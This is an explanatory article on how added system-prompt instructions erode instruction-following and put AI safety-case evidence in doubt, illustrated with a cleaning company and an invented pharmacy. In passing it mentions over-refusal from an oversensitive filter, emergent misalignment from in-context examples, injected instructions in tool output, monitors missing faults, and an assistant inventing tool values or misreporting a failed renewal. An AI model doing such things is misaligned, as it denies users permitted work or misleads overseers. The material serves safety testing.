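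Opus 4.7 also refused the task when the list contained certain combinations of words, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Longer lists were more likely to contain such a combination, even when Arize had deliberately chosen innocuous words, and it had to filter the vocabulary before the test would run properly. Arize guessed that an oversensitive safety filter caused the refusals. Whatever the cause, adding a few words to a list could leave the user with no report at all.

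An average of 99% on a list of 5,000 words still means about 50 are missing. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used a stricter measure, counting an answer only if it broke no rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word count and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the five models at 10 rules, over 160 essays at each number of rules. The last column gives the results expected if the model had followed each rule as reliably as it did with 10 rules and its failures had been independent.

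| Rules | Essays that broke no rule | Expected at constant reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

The 55% calculated earlier for 30 instructions falls between the results for 20 and 40, but it wrongly assumes that the model follows each rule equally reliably however many there are. If failures were independent, the model would have followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Adding rules gave the model more chances to fail and also made it less reliable on the average rule. The added rules weren't harder. Eliav points out that the difficult rules were the five fixed ones, which made up a smaller share of the longer lists. With 80 rules, no model got more than 2% of its essays entirely right.

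Vasileva's rules were much harder, and models could follow far fewer of them at once. Each of 15 models wrote short texts while following 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter of the alphabet. GPT-5.5 did best, but once it had seven rules, it satisfied all of them in fewer than half of its answers. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

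On average, each added rule reduced the success rate on individual rules to about 92% of what it had been. The rate fell most for rules that a model has to keep track of throughout an answer, whereas a ban on a single word kept 89% of its original success rate even with eight or more rules in force. A length limit is therefore one of the instructions more likely to fail as a company adds rules to a prompt, while a requirement to include a particular phone number is probably one of the less likely.

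An instruction can also interfere with the task. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), which surveys such experiments and adds a new one, cites a test by Mittal in which a requirement about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. The length limit in Claude Code had a similar but milder effect. Kutomanov also cites the SEQUOR test, in which models had to follow the same requirements throughout a 50-turn conversation. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more than 11% when there was one requirement and by more than 38% when there were several. The cleaning company's 500 test replies were all first replies, so they could not have shown a decline of this kind.

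### Examples in the prompt

Companies often add sample answers to a prompt as well as instructions, and these samples can affect the model's answers on other subjects too. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues report that narrow examples in the context can have the same effect without any training (cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026).

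That finding shows what can happen, not how likely it is. The risk of harm from the cleaning company's dozen polite answers about limescale is presumably small. But if the company did add examples that changed the assistant's general conduct, tests about limescale would not detect the change.

### When two instructions cannot both hold

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested pairs drawn from 22 instructions whose compliance a program could check. Of the 231 pairs, 15 are impossible to satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". They report that about 12% of the other 216 failed significantly more often than the two instructions' separate success rates would predict, though their confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, lies just below that figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write exactly five bullet points and could include a section headed "Assumptions",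 but it never did both in the same answer.

If a company's instructions clashed as often as that, adding a thirty-first would create three or four new conflicts. The real number is probably lower, since people who write prompts don't choose instructions at random. But a single instruction can conflict with several others. In one case, GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions, including one to use JSON, a strict data format. It used JSON and so broke four of the others, including rules to write everything in lower case and to include a heading. The answer contained no warning about this.

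Vasileva reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that failures are nearly independent and particular pairs hardly matter. But Vasileva's software discarded combinations of rules that could not all hold, which at 12 rules meant about 98% of the combinations it drew. Anand and Chattaraj kept such combinations because nobody screens real prompts for them. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also found that tension between instructions is an important reason why models do worse as the number of instructions grows. Together, these results suggest that conflicts cause many of the failures in unscreened prompts, and that without conflicts, failures are close to independent.

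Vasileva also ran 444 tests with conflicting rules to see which ones the models would break. When told to avoid the letter "e" and to include the word "telephone", the models tended to include the word. In conflicts of this kind, they followed the word requirement over the letter ban 73% of the time and never did the reverse. But when a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers with a certain sum, they followed the ban 91% of the time and never the requirement. The first pattern suggests that the cleaning company's assistant would give out the poison centre's number despite the new line, and the second suggests that it would not, so the company would have to test it to find out.

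Developers partly address conflicts between instructions by ranking them by source. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes this instruction hierarchy as concerning which instruction prevails when sources of different priority disagree. For example, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages.

Models apply such rankings unevenly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models contradictory system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some mostly followed the system instruction, some mostly followed the user's, and for others the source made no difference. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) summarises the results of *IH-Benchmark*, which tested 37 model variants in 2,336 scenarios. Models that reliably put the system prompt above the user were not necessarily good at resisting instructions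 hidden in tool output, such as a web page they had looked up.

Even a perfectly reliable hierarchy would not help with the ban on phone numbers, because the company would put the ban in the system prompt alongside the old instruction about the poison centre, and both would have the same rank.

### Whether stronger models resolve the conflicts

This problem may be temporary. A capable model should infer that a rule about phone numbers was not meant for someone who has swallowed descaler. Arize's rerun shows that models have improved quickly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family gave the system prompt more weight than the smaller ones. Operators can also state which instruction takes priority.

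Anand and Chattaraj tested a version of that last idea. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite lists of instructions to group related ones, merge overlapping ones, and note which instruction takes priority in each conflict. With 8 to 20 instructions, the rewritten lists raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 11 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 3. Sonnet, the strongest of the three, did about 1 point worse, which could easily be chance. Because the rewrite made several changes at once, the priority notes may account for only part of the gains.

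The researchers suggest that a strong model already works out the priorities as it reads. That fits the pattern, but Sonnet still followed only about 60% of its instructions when it had 20. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a random 20 of the 22 instructions will include both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words" about four times in five. No model can satisfy both, and a note on priority only determines which one the model will break.

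In Vasileva's tests, asking a model to plan its answer first did not change the number of rules it could handle. Letting it check and revise its work, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by only one or two.

Stronger models released since these experiments may well do better, but nearly all these tests use rules about format and wording, because a program can check them. None of the tests shows whether a model will break a minor rule to protect someone's life, which is what resolving the conflict sensibly would mean for the cleaning company. *How Language Models Choose Sides* leaves open whether its findings extend to conflicts that affect safety. A strong model may handle safety conflicts better than conflicts over bullet points, since the right answer is more obvious, but this is a guess.

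When someone notices a conflict between two instructions, the company can write the exception into the new line, which is simpler than using a stronger model. For example, the line could read "Never give out phone numbers, except the poison centre's." The model then no longer has to choose between the two instructions, but the revised line still needs testing.

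## Which parts of a safety case an added instruction puts in doubt

The cleaning company has 2,500 test results from before anyone proposed the 40-word limit and must decide which are still valid. This step of change control is called impact analysis, and safety standards prescribe it. According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), engineers who modify software under one such standard, IEC 61508, may have to work out which modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities they must repeat.

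Engineers can trace a change through the separate parts of the safety case, even though a system prompt has no modules in this sense.

### Following the links

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe how to trace the effects of a change through a safety case. They had talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce and read the published work, and found that a change that looked harmless could undermine a claim elsewhere in a long document. Often nobody had written down the assumptions behind that claim.

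Their method starts by drawing the safety case as a diagram, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim stands at the top, the claims that support it stand below, and the evidence is at the bottom. Beside a claim stand the conditions under which it is meant to hold. (The notation calls these "context", which here has nothing to do with the text a model reads.) Lines join each item to whatever depends on it. The engineers then work through five steps:

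1. Recognise that something has changed and that it could matter for safety.
2. Find the changed item in the diagram and put a cross on it. It will be a requirement, a piece of evidence or a condition.
3. Follow the lines from the crossed item. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads up to the claims that rest on it. Doubt about a condition spreads to the claim beside it and also to everything below that claim, because the lower claims inherit the condition.
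4. Decide how to repair the damage. The engineers can lower the requirement, narrow the conditions, or find new evidence, which may first mean changing the design.
5. Repair the argument from the highest damaged claim down, until every claim again rests on evidence. A repair can damage something else, in which case the engineers start again.

For a prompt edit, it helps to add a step to the method and sort the crossed items into three groups. An item is valid if the change cannot affect it, doubtful if it may still be true but nobody has checked, and invalid if the change has made it false. The 40-word limit makes the condition "the system prompt of 1 March" invalid. The 500 replies to poisoning reports are doubtful as evidence about the new version. The condition that the assistant has no access to customer accounts is still valid.

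Kelly and McDermid illustrate the steps with the control system of a nuclear reactor, which must respond within 5 seconds. Two kinds of evidence support the claim that it does. An analysis of the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second figure has lost its support, but the tests still support the 5-second claim, with more than two seconds to spare. The engineers could accept the weaker argument for a while, but repeating the analysis with a corrected tool would be better. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would update the worst-case figure in the safety case and leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

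The example has two protections against change. One is a safety margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. The other is using different kinds of evidence, so that one fault does not spoil all of it. The evidence for an assistant's safety is often less varied than it looks. A company may have run automated tests, hired experts to attack the assistant and held a trial with its own staff, but if all of these used the old prompt, adding a single line to it puts all the results in doubt.

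An added instruction also changes a condition, so it puts everything that depends on that condition in doubt. If the safety case records the system prompt as a condition of the top claim, the method puts a cross on everything below that claim. Kelly and McDermid deliberately made the method pessimistic. The crosses show what the change might affect, and a safety engineer then decides which to investigate and which to dismiss. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for each dismissal, because wrongly dismissing a cross can hide a change's real consequences.

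*Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the published approaches, found that other methods also tend to mark more items than a change affects. The review found that companies still did the work by hand, with frequent errors and at high cost.

### What software can find

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed automating part of the search. Each piece of evidence would carry its own version number and a manifest, which lists everything that went into producing the evidence and the version of each item. Software could then make three checks:

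- whether the argument cites two different versions of the same evidence;
- whether any manifest lists an input that now exists in a newer version;
- which manifests contain the old version of an item that someone knows has changed.

Jaradat and colleagues give the example of a system that monitors the fuel in heavy road vehicles. Running out of fuel is dangerous in such a vehicle because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. Suppose engineers simplify the software by moving the tasks of one component into another, and the design goes up to version 1.1. An earlier analysis had shown that the program could not get stuck in a loop, but its manifest lists an older version of the design. An automated check can therefore flag the analysis as out of date. The engineers then have to rerun the analysis to find out whether the new design can get stuck. Jaradat and colleagues had not yet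 built or tried out the checks.

For the cleaning company, the manifest of the poisoning test would list everything in the baseline and the 500 reports. Once the company adds the word limit, the search returns all 2,500 results, because every test used the system prompt. Listing the prompt line by line would not shorten the list of results, since the model read every line in each test. So for a prompt edit, the automatic search can separate evidence that involved the model reading the prompt from evidence that did not, such as an inspection of the assistant's access rights. A person still has to judge whether the word limit threatens the poison centre's number more than it threatens the advice on mixing bleach, because the search cannot show this.

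A manifest also fails if it omits an input. For example, a manifest that listed only the system prompt would have missed the Claude Code bug of March 2026.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) lists methods that use machine learning or language processing to find the affected parts of a safety case. Another method follows recorded links between the system and the argument, but people still have to remove the false alarms by hand. The paper's own method avoids this by giving claims a precise formal meaning, which suits a claim about response times better than a claim that a warning is clear. Jaradat and Bate point out in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that even a seemingly minor change can have a major impact because the parts of a safety case depend so heavily on one another, so no one can assume in advance that a small edit is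 harmless.

### Safety cases meant to be updated

In both methods, engineers begin work when they learn of a change. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, proposed linking the safety case to the running system instead. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the proposal ties claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and to arguments in a form that can be checked. A management system then revises the safety case semi-automatically as the AI system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the proposal on a safety case about cyberattacks.

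One indicator for the cleaning company could be the share of poisoning reports in which the first reply contains the poison centre's number. If the share fell below a threshold such as 99.5%, the software would mark the claim for re-evaluation. This would catch an effect that nobody had predicted, which impact analysis on paper cannot do. But it would catch the effect only after customers had received bad replies, and it would be slow for rare events. If the site gets two poisoning reports a month and the new prompt makes the assistant fail in 5% of them, the first failure will come after ten months on average. Indicators are better suited to common behaviour, such as the length of replies or the share of questions the assistant refuses.

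Lee and colleagues include indicators in what they call the continuous-evolution pattern, an outline argument for systems that keep changing. It also covers changes to scaffolding, the software around a model, which would presumably include its prompt. The top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." Four things support it:

- the company made the update through a formal change-control procedure, with a way to roll it back;
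- tests show no statistically significant decline in safety from the previous version;
- the indicators stay within limits that the company set beforehand;
- records show that someone reviewed and approved the updated safety case.

The comparison with the previous version is the weak point, because a small test can easily miss a serious decline. If the old version gave a warning in 20 tests out of 20 and the new one in 17 out of 20, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, though three customers in twenty would go unwarned. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the company chooses the largest acceptable decline in advance and must show, with a stated confidence, that the real decline is no larger. They apply it to a government system in which an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for contracts. The model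 and the remaining person disagreed in 2.8% of 200 invented cases, compared with 3.0% for two people. The limit for the difference was 5 percentage points, which would be far too high for warnings about poison.

That case study uses a different pattern, so it doesn't show how continuous evolution works in practice. Other examples are scarce too. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, and at most a tenth of them connected claims to monitoring after release.

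Engineers who write safety cases for self-driving vehicles have also had to deal with changes that come too fast for the procedure. In a set of safety-case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest monitoring the system continually and agreeing beforehand on ranges within which its parameters may change. A range is easy to define for a number. The cleaning company could test word limits of 40 and 80 and perhaps assume that the system would behave similarly at 60. But "be brief" and "be brief and confident" are not points on a numerical scale, so for most wording the company would have to agree beforehand on the kinds of edit allowed, such as new opening hours.

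### A table of re-checks

None of these proposals specifies which tests to repeat after someone adds a line to a prompt. The table below applies Kelly and McDermid's questions to seven kinds of claim that an assistant's safety case might contain. It does not describe an established practice.

| Claim | How an instruction could undermine it | Re-check | When the old evidence can stay |
|---|---|---|---|
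| Dangerous capability: the system cannot give serious help with, for example, making a weapon | It supplies a method, examples or information that the testers did not use | Repeat the capability tests with the new text in place | The testers had already tried stronger prompts, and the line brings no new information or tool |
| Refusals: the assistant declines harmful requests | It asks for compliance ("never turn a customer away") or for a format that leaves no room to decline | Repeat the requests that came closest to succeeding, with a random sample of the rest; repeat all if any succeeds | A filter outside the model blocks the requests, and the line does not affect what the filter reads |
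| Honesty and warnings: replies are accurate and contain the necessary cautions | It limits length, sets a cheerful or confident tone, or bans a topic | Repeat all the warning tests and add cases that the new line makes harder | Software adds the warning to the reply after the model has finished |
| Tool permissions: the assistant cannot take certain actions | It encourages the model to use a tool more often, or without asking first | Confirm the access rights, then test the actions that they still allow | Software blocks the action whatever the model writes, and nobody has changed the access rights |
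| Monitoring: a separate check catches bad output | It changes the length, language or format of what the monitor reads | Run the monitor on new output with known faults and reset its threshold | The monitor watches only events that the line cannot alter |
| Users and setting: the people and uses are those in the safety case | It invites new users, languages or subjects | Review the conditions of use and test with the new users' questions | The audience, language and subjects stay the same |
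| Identity of the tested version: customers get the system that the company tested | Every edit changes the version, and software may add or drop other text | Compare the assembled prompt in the live system with the tested one | Never for the record of the whole system, though evidence that did not involve the prompt can carry over |

Most of the entries in the last column describe a mechanism outside the model, such as a filter, an access right or software that inserts the warning. The entry for dangerous capability instead depends on how thoroughly testers prompted the model. If they failed to get useful help with a weapon even with the best prompts they could devise, an added instruction about word count is unlikely to succeed. If they used only the ordinary prompt, an added instruction is much more likely to change the result.

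The subject of an added line does not show which row applies. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts from four community collections, found that most of the text concerns practical matters such as tools, formats and file handling, with a smaller share about safety and refusals. Most edits will therefore look routine, as a word limit does. The study recommends keeping versions of prompts, running regression tests on them, and checking them for outdated references and contradictions, but it does not match edits to specific tests. It leaves open whether differences between prompts predict differences in behaviour.

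There is some direct evidence on word limits. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on real and false stories, some of the latter from satirical websites. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No country did, but one sample answer names Italy and describes a secret agreement. Some system prompts were neutral, and others asked for a short answer in various wordings, so that no single phrase could account for the result. When asked for brevity, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain why the story is wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better, but the result still justifies putting length limits in the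 row for honesty and warnings.

### A pharmacy sets a word limit

Suppose an online pharmacy runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The pharmacy and its figures are invented. The assistant's safety case rests on four claims, and the pharmacy ran all the tests with a prompt that set no length limit.

- Warnings: if a customer asks about medicines that interact dangerously, the reply states the danger. The pharmacy requires this in at least 99% of cases. Its pharmacists wrote 800 questions, and 799 replies passed.
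- Refusals: the assistant does not help anyone get prescription medicines without a prescription. Testers made 400 attempts, and none succeeded.
- Monitoring: a separate program reads each reply before the customer does and holds back any with a missing or wrong warning. It caught 96% of a set of deliberately faulty replies and held back 1% of good ones.
- Prescriptions: the assistant cannot alter a prescription. An engineer inspected its access rights and found that it can read the records but not write to them.

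The pharmacy now wants to add the line "Answer in at most 60 words". The whole safety case depends on the system prompt, so all four claims are marked with a cross, and a safety engineer reviews them.

The warning claim needs a full re-test. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks about ibuprofen needs to know that the combination can cause serious bleeding, which fits easily in 60 words. But a customer who lists seven medicines has asked about 21 pairs, and several may be dangerous, so the warnings may not all fit. The old questions may include few long lists, because they posed no special difficulty when replies could be any length. The pharmacists should therefore repeat all 800 questions and write some new ones with long lists.

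Refusals need less retesting, because declining takes few words and nothing in the added instruction encourages the assistant to comply. The length limit could still remove a caveat that had made a borderline reply harmless, so the pharmacy might repeat the 60 attempts that came closest to succeeding and 40 others chosen at random, though the right number is a statistical question. If any attempt succeeds, the testers repeat all 400.

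The monitor needs recalibration. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be faulty and holds back any that score above 0.7, a threshold staff chose using long replies. Good replies of 60 words leave out much that good replies used to contain, so the monitor may now score them as faulty. It may also fail to flag a reply whose warning has shrunk to three vague words. Once staff have re-run the warning test, they can take short replies from it, add some with deliberate faults, and choose a new threshold from the scores.

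Too many false alarms would also undermine the safety case. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer in British trains that sounds when a train passes a signal at danger. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. A safety case that assumes they respond would then be wrong, even though the equipment has not changed. Pharmacy staff who review held-back replies could develop the same habit.

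Reviewers also have to consider the warnings and the monitor together. Before the change, 1 reply in 800 lacked its warning, and the monitor missed 4% of planted faults. If it missed real faults at the same rate, a dangerous reply reached a customer about once in 20,000 replies. Suppose that with the word limit, 2% of replies lack the warning and the monitor misses 20% of those. Then 1 reply in 250 gets through, 80 times as many as before. Because the one added line makes missing warnings 16 times as common and monitor misses 5 times as common, the two increases multiply.

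The claim about prescriptions stands because the database rejects any attempt to write to it, whatever text the model produces. Lee and colleagues would call this a control-based claim, which depends on the design of the system around the model, as distinct from an intrinsic claim, which depends on the model's own behaviour. If the pharmacy had only told the assistant in its prompt not to alter prescriptions, the claim would depend on the model obeying one line among many, and the new line would put that in doubt too. As it is, the engineer confirms that nobody has changed the access rights since the inspection and records why the claim needs no further test.

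Suppose the re-test finds that 16 of the 800 replies omit a warning. That is 2%, and the pharmacy allows 1%. The old result had a margin, but the line has used it up. Kelly and McDermid's options for repair now apply:

- The pharmacy could accept 98%. Its pharmacists would presumably object.
- It could narrow the conditions, so that the limit applies only to questions about orders and deliveries. Other software would then have to sort the questions, and the safety case would need evidence that it sorts them correctly.
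- It could reword the line: "Answer in at most 60 words, but never shorten a warning about interactions."

Rewording the instruction changes the prompt again, though it looks like the simplest option. The 800 replies from the re-test came from a different prompt, so they provide little evidence about this one. The monitor will also have to check a mixture of short and long replies, but staff have just set its threshold for short ones.

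### The pharmacy adds a tool

Suppose that instead of limiting the length of replies, the pharmacy adds this line: "When a customer asks for a repeat prescription, renew it with the renewal tool." The line is hardly longer than the one that set the word limit, but it comes with a new program, and engineers have to give the assistant permission to write to the prescription records.

The claim that the assistant cannot alter a prescription is now false, although the word limit did not affect it. The pharmacy needs a narrower claim, for example that the assistant can renew an existing prescription but cannot change the medicine, dose or quantity. An engineer then has to inspect the tool and confirm that software enforces those restrictions.

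The added instruction also puts most of the other claims in doubt. If the assistant fails to refuse a request, it can now send out medicine rather than only produce text, so testers have to repeat all 400 attempts and check what the assistant does as well as what it writes. Some attempts that were harmless before, such as asking for next month's tablets early, might now let someone stockpile a dangerous drug. The monitor checks replies but not requests to the tool, so a renewal could go through before there is a reply to check. The warnings also need new tests, because the old ones don't show whether the assistant would renew warfarin without comment for a customer who has just mentioned taking ibuprofen. The assistant may also report that it has renewed a prescription when the tool has failed.

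Le Jeune and colleagues gave models requests that required a tool but left out some of the information the tool needed. Models tended to invent the missing value instead of holding back, and leaving out information reduced accuracy more than any other disturbance tested. A customer who takes three medicines and writes "renew my tablets" has made this kind of request. *Configuration, Not Conscience* recommends that people who test systems by attacking them concentrate on tool use and data handling, not only on what a model refuses to discuss.

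The users and the setting also change, though less obviously. Anyone could safely ask the old assistant about ibuprofen, but the new one has to identify whose prescription it is renewing. The tool also returns text, such as a doctor's note, which enters the model's context and could contain instructions. The pharmacy's tests never included such text. The tool's description is also part of the context, so if the supplier rewrites it, customers get an untested version of the assistant.

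If the pharmacy later deletes the line, these claims remain in doubt because the tool and the right to write to the records are still in place, and a model may use a tool that nobody has told it to use. Engineers would have to remove both before the findings of the old access-rights inspection are accurate again. Whether a tool like this also creates a legal duty to reassess is a separate question.

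### How far to trust the links

The pharmacy's engineer made an educated guess that a word limit was a serious threat to warnings and a slight one to refusals. Nobody can trace an added instruction through the model's weights to see what it will affect. A company that relies on such guesses to decide which tests to repeat may repeat the wrong ones.

Several of the criticisms Feakins and colleagues make of AI safety cases also count against selective re-checking, though they do not discuss it. They point to a published argument in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. An engineer can then see that a claim and a test are linked but not why, and so cannot tell whether a new instruction breaks the link. They also object to dividing a safety case into separate cases for stages of development, such as a "pretraining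 safety case", because the stages affect one another and the division obscures the whole. Treating warnings, refusals and monitoring as separate rows carries the same risk. In the pharmacy, the 80-fold increase appeared only when somebody considered two rows together.

They also point out that nobody has settled which hazards a safety case for the most capable AI systems should cover. Impact analysis can trace a change only to claims already in the safety case. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, so tracing a change would not have led to one. The problem is worse for general-purpose systems because their development can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) observe in *What’s Your Context*.

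Reassessing everything after every edit can take more time than a company has. Suppose a complete assessment takes the pharmacy's experts three weeks and the company edits its prompt twice a month, so the assessments never catch up. The company would have to give up most edits, including those that make the assistant safer, such as a line about a recalled medicine. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about vehicles, where leaving a fault in place can be riskier than changing the system. Otherwise, the company would keep editing and let the assessments become a formality. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made.

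British safety regulation offers a way to decide how much retesting is enough. Feakins and colleagues describe its principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner of a risk stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. We again infer how this applies to a prompt edit: the principle doesn't excuse a company from repeating tests that a computer can run and mark overnight. For the pharmacy, those may include most of its 1,200 questions and attempts. It is easier to justify repeating only some of the expensive work, such as having pharmacists read replies or hiring experts to attack the system. Bloomfield and colleagues advise more testing, including regression tests, where engineers cannot clearly trace how a change to a machine-learning component affects its requirements.

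Even so, small losses can add up. If each edit may reduce the share of correct warnings by half a percentage point, ten acceptable edits could reduce it by five points. The pharmacy should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed, not just the one before, and repeat the full assessment periodically. Kelly and McDermid allow engineers to postpone a repair and deal with several changes together. In their reactor example, though, other evidence supported the 5-second claim in the meantime, whereas a warning claim tested only with an old prompt has no other evidence to support it.

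After each edit, the pharmacy can also test its engineer's guesses by running a random sample of the expensive checks the engineer decided to skip. If those results have changed too, the engineer has been wrongly dismissing crosses, and the pharmacy needs to repeat the other skipped checks before it releases the edit.

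## Testing an added instruction before release

Anthropic tested its 25-word limit for weeks before release and found nothing wrong. The tests covered too little, and two other changes to Claude Code made it hard to tell from users' complaints what effect the limit had.

### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic wrote the line because Opus 4.7 tends to give long answers, which help it with hard problems but cost more to produce. The company used several methods to shorten the answers, including training and changes to how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning.

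Users had been complaining since early March, about six weeks before the line went live. Three changes overlapped or followed one another closely:

| Change | Dates | Where it had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for users who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in sessions that users resumed after more than an hour |
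| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Because each change affected different users at different times, Anthropic saw what looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the problems harder to diagnose. One of them, a change to how the program displays reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had.

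Complaints alone could not have shown that the length limit was a cause. Quality was presumably recovering after the fixes of 7 and 10 April, so comparing the weeks before and after 16 April would have mixed that recovery with the new loss of quality. Ablation avoids this problem by removing one line and keeping everything else the same.

Anthropic does not say how many tasks were in the test that showed the 3% drop, and "3%" could mean three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. The harm was to coding quality, so the case applies to safety testing only by analogy. Tests too narrow to detect worse code could also fail to detect a missing warning, but the case provides no evidence of how often an added instruction makes an assistant dangerous.

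Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of removing individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to make sure that a line meant for one model reaches only that model. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Anthropic will also add a waiting period, more tests and a gradual release for changes that might make the assistant less capable.

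Customers' records can supply evidence that a company's tests miss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. Still, tracking behavior such as how many files the assistant reads before it changes one could reveal a decline before finished work starts to fail.

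### The same questions under both prompts

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests that runs automatically whenever the prompt template or the model changes. The set includes core tasks and cases that failed in the past. The tests check for breaches, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and don't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word. According to *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda from a workshop, it is still an open question what should count as a regression when outputs vary anyway.

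For the cleaning company, the simplest procedure is to send the same 500 poisoning reports to the assistant with the old prompt and with the new one, then compare the replies report by report. Comparing only the two totals can hide changes that cancel out. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models and counted the test answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across nine combinations of model and task, between 6% and 35% of answers changed. In a 49-question test on the law of hearsay, one model's score fell by only one answer, although eight answers had changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong.

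Those rewrites did much more than add a line. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), people revised instructions themselves, and on average their revisions changed three or four of 20 outputs that they had not seen while editing. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that a prompt may change which facts a model relies on while leaving the quality of its answers almost the same, so a test score can miss the change.

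For safety claims, it matters whether each reply got better or worse. If the new prompt adds the poison centre's number to one reply and removes it from another, the total number of replies that include it stays the same, but a customer who used to get the number no longer does. Staff should read every reply that got worse, whatever the total.

Some replies will differ even if nobody has edited the prompt, because the model selects its words partly at random. If an assistant passes each question 95% of the time and testers run the same prompt twice, it will pass one run and fail the other on an average of 9.5% of questions. So the company should first run the old prompt twice and compare the results to measure this ordinary variation.

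Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Repetition does not widen the range of topics tested, so ten answers about bleach do not show how the system handles questions about descaler.

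The "temperature" setting controls how random the model's choices are. Miller advises testers not to lower it unless customers will get the assistant at the lower setting too, because changing the temperature changes the behaviour under test. Lowering it also may not remove the variation between runs. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that some differences between its results came from rerunning the model, even with the temperature set to zero.

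The company should also withhold some test questions from whoever writes the prompt. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used to choose the prompt, but only 5.2 points on new ones. In one experiment, accuracy was 95.3% when the researchers deliberately let the test questions guide the rewriting and 73.4% when they withheld those questions. A marketing team that rewords its 40-word limit until all 500 reports pass likewise needs new reports for the final check.

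### How much wording matters

The test questions also need varied wording, since customers will not phrase things as the testers did. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave models requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, each in five wordings. In 25% of these sets of five, some responses were safe and others unsafe. In another 21%, all five were unsafe.

Some of the mixed results could be due to chance. A model that answers safely 95% of the time, whatever the wording, would still give mixed results across five wordings about 23% of the time. Testing each wording several times would distinguish chance from an effect of the wording.

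*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), by contrast, found that rewording questions about what to deal with first in a given situation produced no statistically reliable change in choices across four models. A model reworded 285 questions, and the study kept the 262 rewrites that two other models judged faithful. Wording seems to matter most for requests near the boundary between what a model will and will not do, so each question near that boundary is worth testing in several phrasings.

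Both experiments reworded the user's request, and rewording an instruction in the system prompt may have larger effects because it applies to every conversation.

### Removing lines singly and together

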